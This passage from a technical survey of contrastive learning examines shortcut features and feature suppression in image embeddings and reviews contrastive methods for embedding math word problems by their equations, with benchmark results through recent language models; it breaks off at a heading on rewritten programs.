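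If all 255 negatives are near-misses that share the anchor's setting, the same network gives every candidate a cosine of 1 and its loss returns to 5.55, the same as random guessing. In the 16-bit case, one near-miss per anchor raises the loss from 0.003 to about 0.69, and seven raise it to about 2.08. The network can then improve only by finding something that differs between the anchor and its near-misses.

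### Competing digits and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested this kind of competition on images in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They used SimCLR, a standard method that randomly alters each image twice, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, then treats the two versions as a positive pair and the other images in the batch as negatives. To find out what a network had learned, they froze it and trained a linear classifier, a kind of probe, on its internal representation. The probe does well only if the feature it is tested on is easy to read off from the representation.

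In one experiment, a handwritten digit was stamped onto each photograph in nine places. Networks trained on object labels recognized the objects about equally well however many different digit images were used. For SimCLR networks, a larger number of different digit images made the digit a better clue to which photograph a crop came from. As this number grew, the accuracy of a probe on the SimCLR networks rose for digits and fell steeply for objects. Changing the batch size made a negligible difference.

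Another experiment put two digits on a blank canvas and enlarged one of them, keeping the other at 20 by 20 pixels. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on the smaller digits.

| Width of the other digit in pixels | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
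| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

At the higher temperature, making one digit three times as wide as its neighbour was enough to lower accuracy on the smaller digit most of the way to that of an untrained network. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. SimCLR's accuracy did not drop with eight equal-sized digits on the same canvas, so crowding does not explain the loss. The lower temperature, which concentrates training on the closest negatives, delayed the drop but did not prevent it.

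The third experiment closely resembles the arithmetic above. Chen and colleagues gave each image extra channels containing a random whole number in binary, and left these channels untouched when they altered the picture, so both members of a pair carried the same number. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and a memory of earlier negatives did not prevent this. Chen and colleagues attributed the result to the part of the loss that spreads the embeddings out, which stops improving after a few bits. They estimated that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

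The same bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by compressing its input and reconstructing it. The images and model size were the same, which suggests that the contrastive objective caused the greater harm. Reconstruction rewards a network for keeping whatever is in the image, while a contrastive loss rewards it only for telling images apart.

Ordinary contrastive training works well because engineers remove the easy features by hand. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so SimCLR distorts the colours at random, and its representations are much worse without that step. Word problems have no equally simple alteration. Swapping a few words in a problem about a baker leaves the setting the same, and replacing the setting while keeping the equation requires someone to know the equation.

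Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their datasets were not fully realistic. *CytoNet* (2025), a study of microscope images of the human brain, provides some later evidence from ordinary data. It shows the nearest neighbours of four randomly chosen patches in a SimCLR embedding. The neighbours mostly shared the patch's tissue appearance and pattern of blood vessels, but often came from a different cortical area. Four patches are only an illustration, but the shortcut was already present in the images. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports an experiment with a deliberately added shortcut, a small watermark unique to each CIFAR-10 image. The SimCLR loss quickly dropped to zero with the watermark and fell much more slowly without it.

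### Why the lowest possible loss can leave a feature out

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder (the network that computes the embedding) can suppress features even when training is complete. They modelled an input as the product of several independent features. By their definitions, an encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if inputs with different values of it have embeddings in separate regions.

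With an unlimited number of negatives, the InfoNCE loss splits into two parts, alignment and uniformity. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of a positive pair. Uniformity is lowest when the embeddings, which all have length 1, are spread evenly over the unit sphere. Suppose that colour and shape each have values spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension. An encoder that outputs only the colour minimises both parts of the loss, because it gives both members of a positive pair the same embedding and its outputs cover the sphere evenly. An encoder that outputs only the shape reaches the same minimum, so an encoder can minimise the loss while entirely ignoring one of the two features.

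This proves a tie but doesn't show which encoder training will find. It also assumes that one feature is rich enough to fill the whole embedding. A feature with ten possible values isn't rich enough, because a network that embedded only that feature would confuse each image with about a tenth of its negatives, and could lower its loss by learning something else. So the theorem alone does not predict that the baker's rolls will suppress the baker's division, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

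Robinson and colleagues ran their experiment on Trifeature, a set of artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They trained 33 networks with different settings and compared each network's InfoNCE loss with the errors of linear probes. Networks with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour and more on shape and texture. Among seven networks trained on photographs with superimposed digits, those with a lower loss were better at recognising digits and worse at recognising objects. These are correlations between networks that differed in several settings, so they don't prove that reducing the loss caused the extra errors. Still, choosing the network with the lowest loss would have tended to select one that was poor at shape.

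### Harder negatives and their cost

Robinson and colleagues then made the task harder by lowering the temperature and by sampling more negatives already close to the anchor. On Trifeature, easy settings led to good probe accuracy on colour and poor accuracy on shape and texture. Hard settings reversed this, lowering accuracy on colour and raising it on shape and texture.

A second theorem helps explain the trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses that feature. Images of the same colour can be hard negatives for a network that relies on colour. Concentrating training on them forces the network to use shape or texture, but it also removes the reason to represent colour. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) restates this theorem and attributes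 the suppression to the uniformity term, which several features can satisfy.

The trade seems good for a structural embedding, because training should remove the surface. However, suppressing the setting in this technical sense does not ensure that problems with the same structure lie together across settings. Suppose there are only two structures, every batch contains problems from a single setting, and the positives are light rewordings. A network could put the baker's division problems at the north pole of the sphere and his subtraction problems at the south pole, and do the opposite for the runner. It would separate the structures perfectly within each setting. It would also suppress the setting by definition, because the distribution of embeddings would be the same for both settings. Yet the baker's division problems would lie next to the runner's subtraction problems.

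The loss allows this because no term compares a baker with a runner. The proof builds its encoder by choosing a separate solution for each value of the constant feature. Near-misses can therefore stop a network from relying on the setting, but they can't bring the baker and the runner together. Doing so requires positive pairs whose members come from different settings.

An experiment on sound gives the best recent evidence about which negatives matter. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, worked with a model that learns to match recordings with captions. Adding a large amount of speech to its training data raised its accuracy at recognizing spoken keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognizing emotions from 35% to 21%. Tonmoy then tried to restore the emotions with two further sets of recordings:

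- **Fixed sentences.** In 7,442 clips, 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions. Clips often differ in how the actor speaks and not in the words. After 150 training steps, emotion accuracy was 51% and keyword accuracy was 85%.
- **Varied scenes.** The other set has 29,428 clips, and every caption names an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. After the same number of passes through the data, emotion accuracy had changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

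A caption in the larger set might mention a man yelling with ducks nearby. Few other captions mention ducks, so the model can match the clip to its caption without representing how the man sounds. Training doesn't teach the model to use caption words that it doesn't need for matching.

The two sets differ in many other ways, so Tonmoy also rearranged the larger set while keeping its audio. Putting clips with similar scenes into the same batch did not improve emotion accuracy. Making the captions less varied, until emotion was what distinguished them, raised emotion accuracy by 8.9 points over three runs but lowered keyword accuracy. The simpler captions may also have resembled the emotion names in the test more closely, which would account for part of the gain. The failure of similar scenes to help agrees with Hill's number task, where confusing wrong answers helped mainly when they fitted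 a competing relation. A useful hard negative has to match the anchor in everything except the feature the network should learn.

### Two attempts to keep several features

Robinson and colleagues wanted networks to learn new features without giving up old ones. Their method, implicit feature modification, alters the embeddings during training. It moves the positive a small distance ε away from the anchor and each negative the same distance towards it, which are the changes that increase the loss most. Both movements follow the direction of the anchor's own embedding, so the result is very simple to compute:

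L_ε = −ln( exp((s₊ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s₊ − ε)/τ) + Σ exp((sₖ + ε)/τ) ) )

The positive's score falls by ε and every negative's score rises by ε, so in effect the positive's score has to exceed each negative's by an additional 2ε. Training then uses the average of L_ε and the ordinary loss. The reasoning is that the altered embeddings contain less of the features the network has been using to tell the positive from the negatives, so the network has to use additional features.

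In the baker's example without the near-miss among the negatives, the twin had a cosine of 0.40, the water tank had 0.05, and the loss at τ = 0.1 was 0.03. With ε = 0.1, the scores become 0.30 and 0.15, and the altered loss is 0.20. This higher loss may lead the network to learn a second feature, but with the near-miss still missing, the network may just as well reduce the loss by pushing the water tank further away.

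On Trifeature, the method raised probe accuracy on colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tried. The gains on natural images were small, with accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rising from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the embedding could predict a larger share of the variation in a breathing measure, up from 0.566 to 0.615. The paper reports improvements on every outcome in that dataset, but this depends on choosing the best ε for each one. At ε = 0.1, which was best for the breathing measure, accuracy on one type of emphysema fell slightly, from 55.7% to 55.3%.

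Three years later, the method did less well in a comparison by another group. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang team behind CoPINet) proposed training in stages instead. They first train a network in the usual way and sort its embeddings into clusters. Inputs in the same cluster presumably share the features the network has learned. They then train another network, drawing negatives only from the anchor's own cluster, so those features no longer help distinguish the anchor from its negatives. After further rounds, they concatenate the embeddings from all stages, which keeps the early features available.

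The table gives the accuracy of linear probes. One dataset pairs each CIFAR photograph with an unrelated handwritten digit in an extra channel, and another contains celebrity photographs. Feature dropout disturbs the input image instead of the embedding.

| Method | Shape (Trifeature) | Smiling (celebrities) | Object (CIFAR) | Digit in the extra channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
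| Implicit feature modification | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Feature dropout | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Training in three stages | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Implicit feature modification nearly solved the shape problem but left the network close to guessing (0.10) on the CIFAR objects. Training in stages raised that score from 0.29 to 0.87, and the network still recognized the digits. Staged training also used three networks and a longer embedding, which could have helped on its own, but another of the group's experiments makes that unlikely. With only two clusters per stage, the digits kept suppressing the objects through stage four, and the network switched abruptly to objects at stage five. Extra networks alone did little until the clusters were fine enough to keep the network from relying on the digit.

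Batch size limits how finely the method can cluster the data. With K clusters in each of N stages, it can split the data into Kᴺ groups, and each group should still be large enough to fill a batch. For 50,000 examples and batches of 256, five clusters per stage allow three stages (125 groups) but not four (625).

The results on a large pretrained model were more mixed. CLIP, which matches images with captions, gives almost the same embedding to a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. The MMVP benchmark collects such pairs. Additional training in stages raised the average score of the larger of two CLIP models from 20.0% to 32.6%, but its score on orientation and direction, the category that covers the rabbits, fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Scores move in steps of 6.7 points, which implies 15 items per category, so the model went from four correct answers to one in that category.

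Joining the stages also causes a problem for structural search that a linear probe would not reveal. A probe can learn to ignore part of the embedding, but a cosine uses all of it. If each stage's embedding has length 1, the cosine between two joined embeddings is the average of the stages' cosines. Suppose a near-miss has a cosine of 0.9 to the anchor in a stage that learned settings and 0.1 in a stage that learned equations, and the structural twin has the reverse. Both average 0.5, so a nearest-neighbour search would not favour the twin, even though the embedding contains the structure.

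### When contrastive training recovers what a pair has in common

In the same year as Robinson's results, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a more optimistic theorem in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divided the variables behind an input into content, which stays the same across a positive pair, and style, which may change. They proved that, under certain conditions, training for alignment and high entropy (a measure of how widely the embeddings spread) yields an embedding that contains all of the content and nothing else. InfoNCE approaches this training objective as the number of negatives grows.

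The argument has two steps. If the embedding depended on style, the two members of some pairs would have different embeddings, and alignment would suffer. Among the embeddings that depend only on content, those that keep all of it can spread out most. Unlike many earlier results, the theorem allows the variables to depend on one another, and content may even cause style. Its conditions are demanding, though:

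- Content is exactly the same in both members of every pair.
- Every style variable changes in some pairs, and its new value can fall anywhere in some region around the old one.
- All variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- A smooth and reversible process turns the variables into the input.
- The embedding has as many dimensions as the content, and training finds the best solution with unlimited data.

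The last condition explains why this theorem doesn't contradict Robinson's. In Robinson's proof, colour alone fills the embedding, leaving no room for shape. Von Kügelgen's embedding has exactly enough room for all the content, and must use all the content to spread out fully. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an embedding with too few dimensions kept only a mixture of the content, while one with too many used the spare dimensions for style.

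They tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables, and measured how much of the variation in each block a flexible probe could predict from the embedding. The probe predicted between 0.98 and 1.00 of the variation in content in every version. It predicted 0.07 of the variation in style when the two blocks were independent, but 0.80 when content influenced style. An embedding of content alone would also predict style in the 0.80 case, because content there carries information about style. Similarly, if most word problems about sharing out rolls are division problems, a probe could predict the topic from an embedding that represents only division, so a successful surface probe does not prove that the embedding stores surface features.

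Their experiments on rendered images were less encouraging. Each image showed one of seven objects under coloured lights. Both images in every pair showed the same object, so by the theorem the representation should have retained it as content. It did so only when they altered the images in certain ways.

| Difference between the two members of a pair | Accuracy on the object | Background colour predicted (1 = perfectly) |
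|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Position changed in the scene before rendering | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With small crops alone, the network learned the background colour perfectly but identified the object no better than chance. Adding colour distortion removed the shortcut, and accuracy on the object rose to 100%. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the scene itself instead of the finished picture, the network learned the object even though the background colour was still available. They suggested that cropping and recolouring break the theorem's conditions, for instance by changing several variables together. They also warned that the choice of alteration defines what counts as content.

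For word problems, the theorem requires that the members of a pair differ in surface and share only their structure. Text fails some of the other conditions because words are not continuous variables. The requirement that all combinations occur means pairing every setting with every equation, as in Veldhuis's grid.

Even an ideal result would guarantee only that some reversible function could recover the content from the embedding, not that similar equations lie close together. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally separate these two properties in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*. They count a feature as suppressed if no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers reproduces it exactly, even when the information is present in another form. Few real embeddings would pass such a strict test, but the distinction is still useful because a cosine search cannot undo a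 complicated encoding.

### Proxies that survive both requirements

Even if both requirements are met, so that every positive pair matches two problems with the same equation and entirely different settings, wordings and numbers, some simple features stay constant. The baker's problem and the runner's problem each contain two numbers, as will any other simple problem with the equation x = a ÷ b. The length of the equation is constant too. If an equation uses each number in the text once, it has one operation fewer than it has numbers, so a network can estimate the length by counting numerals. Such a feature is a structural proxy, meaning that it correlates with the structure but isn't enough to determine how to solve the problem.

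The count is content by the theorem's definition because it never changes within a pair, so varying the surface more thoroughly will not remove it. It would do no harm in an embedding that contained the whole equation, but training may produce an embedding that contains much less. For example, a batch might contain 256 problems with 16 equally common equations, four for each count of numbers from two to five. At a very low temperature, a network that represents the equation perfectly has a loss of about 2.80, because around 16 of the negatives share the anchor's equation by chance. A network that only counts numbers has a loss of about 4.16. Guessing gives 5.55, so counting alone achieves half of the possible reduction. Adding one yes-or-no cue that splits each group of four equations evenly lowers the loss to 3.48 and achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction.

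A network that has learned only to count the numbers in a problem can still score well on an out-of-distribution test that changes the topic. Problems about electrical resistors also contain numbers to count, so this proxy carries over to new domains just as the equation does.

The baker's near-miss does expose a network that relies on counting terms, because x = a − b has the same number of terms as x = a ÷ b. Near-misses that change the number of terms would not. If the baker shares out 24 rolls among 6 bags and then eats 2 from each, the equation becomes x = a ÷ b − c, and a network can tell the two problems apart just by counting terms.

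The original near-miss doesn't rule out every proxy either. The baker's division problem contains the words "equally" and "each", and the runner's contains "equal" and "each", but the near-miss, a subtraction problem, contains none of them. A network that only matched the word "each" would therefore place the runner close to the baker and the near-miss further away, as a structural embedding should. To detect such a network, the negatives would have to include a problem such as "A baker fills 6 bags with 24 rolls each. How many rolls does he need?" This has the same baker, the same two numbers and the word "each", but the pupil has to multiply instead of divide.

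## Math word problems grouped by their equations, 2021 to 2023

Arithmetic solvers relied on single words such as "each". Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, built a network that received the words of a problem but not their order. It solved 77.9% of the problems in MAWPS, a standard English collection, and 51.2% of those in ASDiv-A, a harder one. For most problems, it attended to a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The network attended to "every" and correctly answered 3 × 8. When the problem instead gave the total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, the network again attended to "every" and incorrectly answered 3 × 24.

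Patel and colleagues also took three full solvers trained on complete problems and tested them on problems with the question sentence deleted. The best of them, Graph2Tree, still solved 77.7% of the MAWPS problems and 64.4% of the ASDiv-A problems, compared with 88.7% and 82.2% with the questions included. Always giving the most common equation would have scored about 20%. Some of this is sensible guessing, since most people told that Jack has 8 pens and gives 3 to Mary would expect the question to be how many he has left. But a test with such predictable questions can't show whether a solver uses them.

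The team therefore wrote SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems, by altering 100 problems from ASDiv-A. Some alterations keep the story and change the equation. For example, in a problem where Allan and Jake bring balloons to a park, the question changes from how many they have in all to how many more Jake has. Others keep the equation and change the order of the phrases or add an irrelevant number. Graph2Tree solved 43.8% of SVAMP after training on both older collections, and the network without word order solved 18.3%.

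Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of SVAMP problems with two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three. The drop on ASDiv-A was smaller, from 93.3% to 59.0%. When a problem includes an unneeded number, the count of numbers is a less reliable guide to the length of the equation, so part of the extra drop on SVAMP may come from solvers that used this count to infer the equation's structure.

### Equation trees as a source of pairs

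Later in 2021, Li, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures* that solvers learned each problem in isolation and overlooked what problems with the same equation have in common. They proposed contrastive training as a remedy. Their solver combined BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, with a decoder, a second network that writes the equation.

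The method derives a label for each problem's structure from its solution equation. It first replaces the numbers with placeholders in order of appearance, so the baker's division problem becomes n₁ ÷ n₂. It then turns the equation into a tree, with the last operation to be carried out at the top and its two inputs below it. Either input can be a smaller tree. The tree for n₁ ÷ n₂ has three nodes, with the division sign above n₁ and n₂.

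A problem counts as a positive if its whole tree, or any smaller tree inside it, has the same structure as the anchor's tree. It counts as a negative if its tree has the same number of nodes but different operators. The baker's problem could form this triple:

- **Anchor.** The baker shares out 24 rolls equally among 6 bags. The equation is n₁ ÷ n₂, with three nodes.
- **Positive.** A runner covers 45 kilometres in 5 equal stages and has finished 2 kilometres of the first. How much of that stage is left? The equation is n₁ ÷ n₂ − n₃, with five nodes, and the anchor's tree sits inside it.
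- **Negative.** The baker's near-miss asks how many of the 24 rolls are left over. The equation is n₁ − n₂, with three nodes.

The decoder computes a vector for each operator and number in the tree, and an operator's vector represents everything below it. The contrastive loss compares the vector for the anchor's division sign with the vectors for the division sign inside the runner's tree and the minus sign at the top of the negative's tree. The comparison leaves out the runner's subtraction.

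The contrastive loss, L_cl, is a triplet margin loss on the cosines between these vectors. Li and colleagues set the margin to 0.2. If the anchor's cosine is 0.55 with the positive and 0.70 with the negative, the loss is 0.70 − 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.35.

The full training loss is L = L_eq + αL_cl, where L_eq is the ordinary loss for writing the correct equation and α sets the weight of the contrastive loss, L_cl. The experiments used α = 5, so this triple would add 1.75 to the equation loss. Training had two stages because some problems have no positive example, such as those whose solution is a single value with no operator. The solver first trained on the triples with both losses, then continued on the full original dataset.

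These rules weaken the counting proxy, because the anchor and the negative have equations of the same length, while the positive's equation may be longer. But the rules set no condition on wording, so a subtraction problem about lorries qualifies as a negative just as the baker's subtraction problem does. In a dataset with thousands of problems, most negatives will have a different story from the anchor's, so near-misses occur only by chance.

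### What the solver had learned without the contrastive loss

Li and colleagues first examined a solver trained only to write equations. They collected 20 pairs of problems with similar wording but different equations, and 20 pairs with the same equation but different settings. At each BERT layer, they averaged the vectors of all the words in a problem and computed the cosine similarity for each pair. The pairs with similar wording had higher similarity in the early layers, but their similarity fell with depth while that of the same-equation pairs rose. Forty hand-collected pairs are enough to show the direction of the effect, but not to measure its strength across a whole dataset.

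The team also averaged the vectors of each equation's problems to find a centre. Problems far from their centre were more likely to be solved incorrectly. The decoder works from the encoder's vectors, so when a problem lies among those of another equation, the decoder is likely to produce that equation instead. But the link doesn't prove that distance causes errors, because unusually worded problems may be both harder to solve and further from the centre.

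Both findings make it less obvious what a contrastive loss could add, since ordinary training already supplied the equations and grouped problems by them. One difference is that the equation loss is computed separately for each problem, so it can be low even when two problems with the same equation have distant vectors, as long as the decoder turns both into that equation. The contrastive loss penalizes the distance between those vectors.

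### Small gains in one language, larger ones across two

The team tested the method on Math23k, a Chinese collection of primary-school problems, and on an adapted version of MathQA, an English one. In the two-language version, the team trained the solver on both collections, using a multilingual BERT. The positive examples for a Chinese problem came from the English data, and the negative examples came from the Chinese data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

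| Training data | Contrastive loss | Math23k | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | No | 82.4 | 75.1 |
| One language | Yes | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| Two languages | No | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| Two languages | Yes | 83.9 | 76.3 |

Math23k has 1,000 test problems, so the 0.8-point gain in one language is eight problems. The sampling error of a single score at this level is about 1.2 points. The net gain would also be eight if the contrastive loss had corrected 34 answers and made 26 others wrong. In 60 coin tosses, a split at least that uneven occurs more than a third of the time.

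The second stage of training also makes the comparison harder to interpret. After the first stage, the contrastive solver's accuracy on Math23k was 82.5%, and it had solved one more problem than the baseline. It reached 83.2% only after further training on the original data, and the baseline had no second stage. The first stage also leaves out problems without positives, which may have limited the solver's accuracy.

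The two-language gains of 3.4 and 2.8 points are harder to attribute to chance. The loss pushes the network to discard language, an obvious surface feature, because a network that embedded only language would give every negative pair a cosine of 1 and every positive pair a lower one. But the two-language baseline was lower than the one-language baseline, and most of the gain made up for that difference. The best two-language score is only 0.7 points above the best one-language score on Math23k, and the two are equal on MathQA.

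Li and colleagues also varied the pairs in the two-language version.

| Positives | Negatives | Math23k | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| Whole equation matches | Same size, different operators | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Whole or partial tree matches | Random | 82.3 | 75.8 |
| Whole or partial tree matches | Same size, different operators | 83.9 | 76.3 |

Random negatives alone produced about half of the gain on Math23k and four-fifths of it on MathQA. The margin affected accuracy about as much as the choice of pairs did. Across five margins, accuracy on Math23k ranged from 81.8% to 83.9%, and every setting beat the baseline.

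All these test problems came from the same collections as the training problems, so a shortcut that worked in training would probably work in the test. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation of Intelligence*, compared older solvers on a common set of benchmarks. The contrastive solver scored 87.2% on MAWPS but 32.4% on SVAMP, where Graph2Tree scored 31.9%. The contrastive solver therefore still had the weakness that Patel and colleagues had found. The comparison doesn't include the same solver without its contrastive loss, so we can't tell whether the loss helped on SVAMP.

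### Where equations fail as labels of structure

Equations are convenient labels because word-problem datasets already contain one for every problem, but the same solution can often be written in several ways. Suppose a baker has 24 rolls, sells 6 and eats 2. One annotator may write 24 − 6 − 2 and another 24 − (6 + 2). Both expression trees have five nodes, and their operators differ, so two problems annotated in these ways would qualify as a negative pair under Li's rule. Training would then push their representations apart even though the problems have the same structure.

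The team's scores suggest that alternative equations are common. On Math23k, the one-language baseline produced the annotated equation for 71.2% of the problems but the right answer for 82.4%, so it solved about one problem in nine with a different equation.

Grouping by equation can also wrongly put problems with different structures together. The equation n₁ − n₂ fits both a problem about a boy who gives away some of his pencils and one about a boy who has more marbles than stones, but a teacher might count taking away and comparing as different structures.

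### Choosing pairs by wording as well as equation

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Textual Enhanced Contrastive Learning for Solving Math Word Problems*, objected that Li's method ignored the text when selecting pairs. For each anchor, they chose a positive with exactly the same equation and the least similar wording. As the negative, they chose the most similarly worded problem among those whose equations were as close as possible to the anchor's without being the same. In their example, the anchor is about Dave, who gives away some boxes of chocolates and counts the pieces he has left. The positive is about a builder installing windows, and the negative is about a girl who eats some of her Halloween sweets.

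Text similarity was measured by counting shared sequences of words. The contrastive loss was InfoNCE, and the negatives for each anchor included problems from the other triples in the batch. This mix of near-misses and less closely related problems should discourage the model from treating similar wording as a sign that two problems have the same equation, or that they have different ones.

The team also generated new problems in two ways. One moves the question to the front and renumbers the quantities in the equation. The other turns the unknown into a given and asks for one of the original numbers. For example, the baker's problem might state that each bag holds 4 rolls and ask how many bags there are. The equation often changes even though the wording stays nearly the same.

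They tested the solver on Math23k, ASDiv-A and two sets of altered problems. HE-MWP has 400 Chinese problems that they created with their own alteration methods. Adv-ASDiv-SP has 239 paraphrased problems from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers* (Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021). In that paper, paraphrases designed to mislead solvers cut Graph2Tree's accuracy on ASDiv-A from 77.4% to 23.8%.

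| Training | Math23k | ASDiv-A | HE-MWP | Adv-ASDiv-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | 82.9 | 73.4 | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| Pairs from the training set | 84.1 | 74.2 | 57.2 | 63.7 |
| Pairs from the training set and generated problems | 85.0 | 74.6 | 69.5 | 66.9 |

The gain of 14 points on HE-MWP is the largest any of these solvers achieved on altered problems, but the test used the same kinds of alteration as the generated training problems. With pairs from the original training set alone, the gain was 1.7 points, or seven problems. The paraphrases are a fairer test of new wordings, since another group wrote them. Accuracy on the paraphrases rose by 7 points, which is only about 17 of the 239 problems. More than half of that gain came without any generated training problems.

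Shen and colleagues measured how much the extra problems helped without a contrastive loss. Training on the ordinary data plus the problems with the question moved to the front raised accuracy on Math23k from 82.9% to 84.9%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 85.2%. With the problems that ask for a different number, accuracy was 84.8% without the contrastive loss and 86.4% with it. The extra problems therefore explain most of the improvement in the first case and more than half in the second. The comparison covered only Math23k, so it is unclear whether the extra problems alone would also have raised scores on the altered problems.

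Shen's results disagree with Li's on how exactly a positive example should match. Li's solver did better with partial matches. In Shen's experiments, exact matches beat near ones under every method of choosing the text, and near matches with randomly chosen text scored 82.3%, below the baseline. This is probably because Li's loss compares only the matching parts of two trees, while Shen's pulls whole problems together, including the steps they don't share.

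Shen's exact matching treats n₁ ÷ n₂ and n₂ ÷ n₁ as different equations, although the only difference may be whether the text mentions the rolls or the bags first. A solver needs that distinction to write the equation correctly, but for an embedding meant to group problems by structure, it makes the label depend partly on the order of mention, which is a surface feature.

### Looser matches and wrong equations

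Liang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Analogical Math Word Problems Solving with Enhanced Problem-Solution Association*, instead matched only the top of the equation tree. Two problems were a positive pair if they had the same top operator, or the same top operator and the same operator directly below it on the left. This let an easy problem pair with a harder one that ends in the same step. A small network, rather than cosine similarity, scored how analogous each pair was.

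The method also contrasts the correct equation with wrong ones. To make the wrong ones, it finds the symbol in the correct equation that most affects how well the equation appears to fit the problem, then replaces it with each alternative of the same type. For the baker's n₁ ÷ n₂, changing the division sign would give wrong equations such as n₁ − n₂ and n₁ × n₂. A second small network is trained to distinguish the right equation from the wrong ones, and its output is used in the solver's training loss.

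Adding the full method to MWP-BERT, a solver pretrained on word problems, raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.6% on Math23k and from 77.2% to 79.6% on MathQA. On Math23k, the analogy part and the contrast between equations each reached 85.3% on its own. Extending the match to three operators lowered the analogy score to 85.1%.

Liang and colleagues reported that the gain was concentrated in long problems. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.3% on problems with three operators and from 60.6% to 78.8% on those with four. But the four-operator group has only about 33 problems, so its rise amounts to six more correct answers, too few to be good evidence of transfer from easy problems to hard ones. The breakdown also doesn't match the overall result, since its gains add up to about 25 problems out of 1,000, while the overall score rose by 10 problems.

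One of the team's examples shows that a solver may be able to answer a Math23k test problem by recognizing its phrasing. The problem asks how many more days it will take to finish 2,640 cartons after 240 are made in 3 days. The training set has a problem about a road and another about water pipes, both with the same sequence of facts and almost the same question. The new solver got the test problem right, while MWP-BERT got it wrong. Neither Liang's team nor Shen's reported a score on SVAMP.

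Two papers used equations without relying on a contrastive loss between problems. In *Learning by Analogy*, Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2023) generated several questions about the same story, each with its own equation. A solver that ignores the question can't do well on such data. In *MWPRanker*, Goel, V and Goyal (2023) searched for similar problems by predicting each problem's equation and comparing the equations. Two annotators judged the results of 40 queries. They accepted 85% of the results on ASDiv-A, compared with 43% for a search by text embedding. If the aim is only to find problems with the same equation, predicting the equation may be simpler than reshaping the embedding.

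### General language models overtake the specialized solvers

General language models have since displaced these solvers. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solved 88.9% of SVAMP when prompted to reason step by step, while Li's contrastive solver solved 32.4%. The general models had no contrastive training on equations, and their scores don't show how they group problems internally.

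The distinction between wording and structure still matters when choosing worked examples for a prompt. *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems* (2024) reports that examples similar in meaning to the problem lowered accuracy on SVAMP, probably because they differed from it only in their numbers or what they asked for. Examples chosen for similar logic worked better.

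Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, tested five OpenAI models, up to GPT-5. One of them, o3, solved all 213 standard problems in each of five attempts. The team wrote 20 of these problems to match published exam questions in a different setting, so memory of the originals can't fully explain the result. On a sample of 100 SVAMP problems, the four newer models gave acceptable answers about 92 to 93% of the time. Nine of those 100 problems made no sense, so calculation alone could not raise the score much.

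The models did worse when the right response was not to calculate. They declined to answer the study's nonsensical problems only about a third of the time, mostly when the question clearly had nothing to do with the numbers, as when a problem lists the sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age. Even o3 calculated an answer to 29% of the nonsensical problems.

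## Programs, algorithms and control tasks grouped by what they do, 2020 to 2023

Software offers more exact labels than equations, which proved imperfect for word problems. A compiler can rewrite a program without changing what it computes, an algorithm leaves a record of every step, and in a simple game a computer can work out the best move from every position. Researchers can therefore produce many positive pairs without asking anyone to judge whether two items are alike.

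These methods build equivalent items instead of searching for them. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. It is much easier to start from one program and make changes that cannot affect its results.

### Rewritten programs as positive pairs

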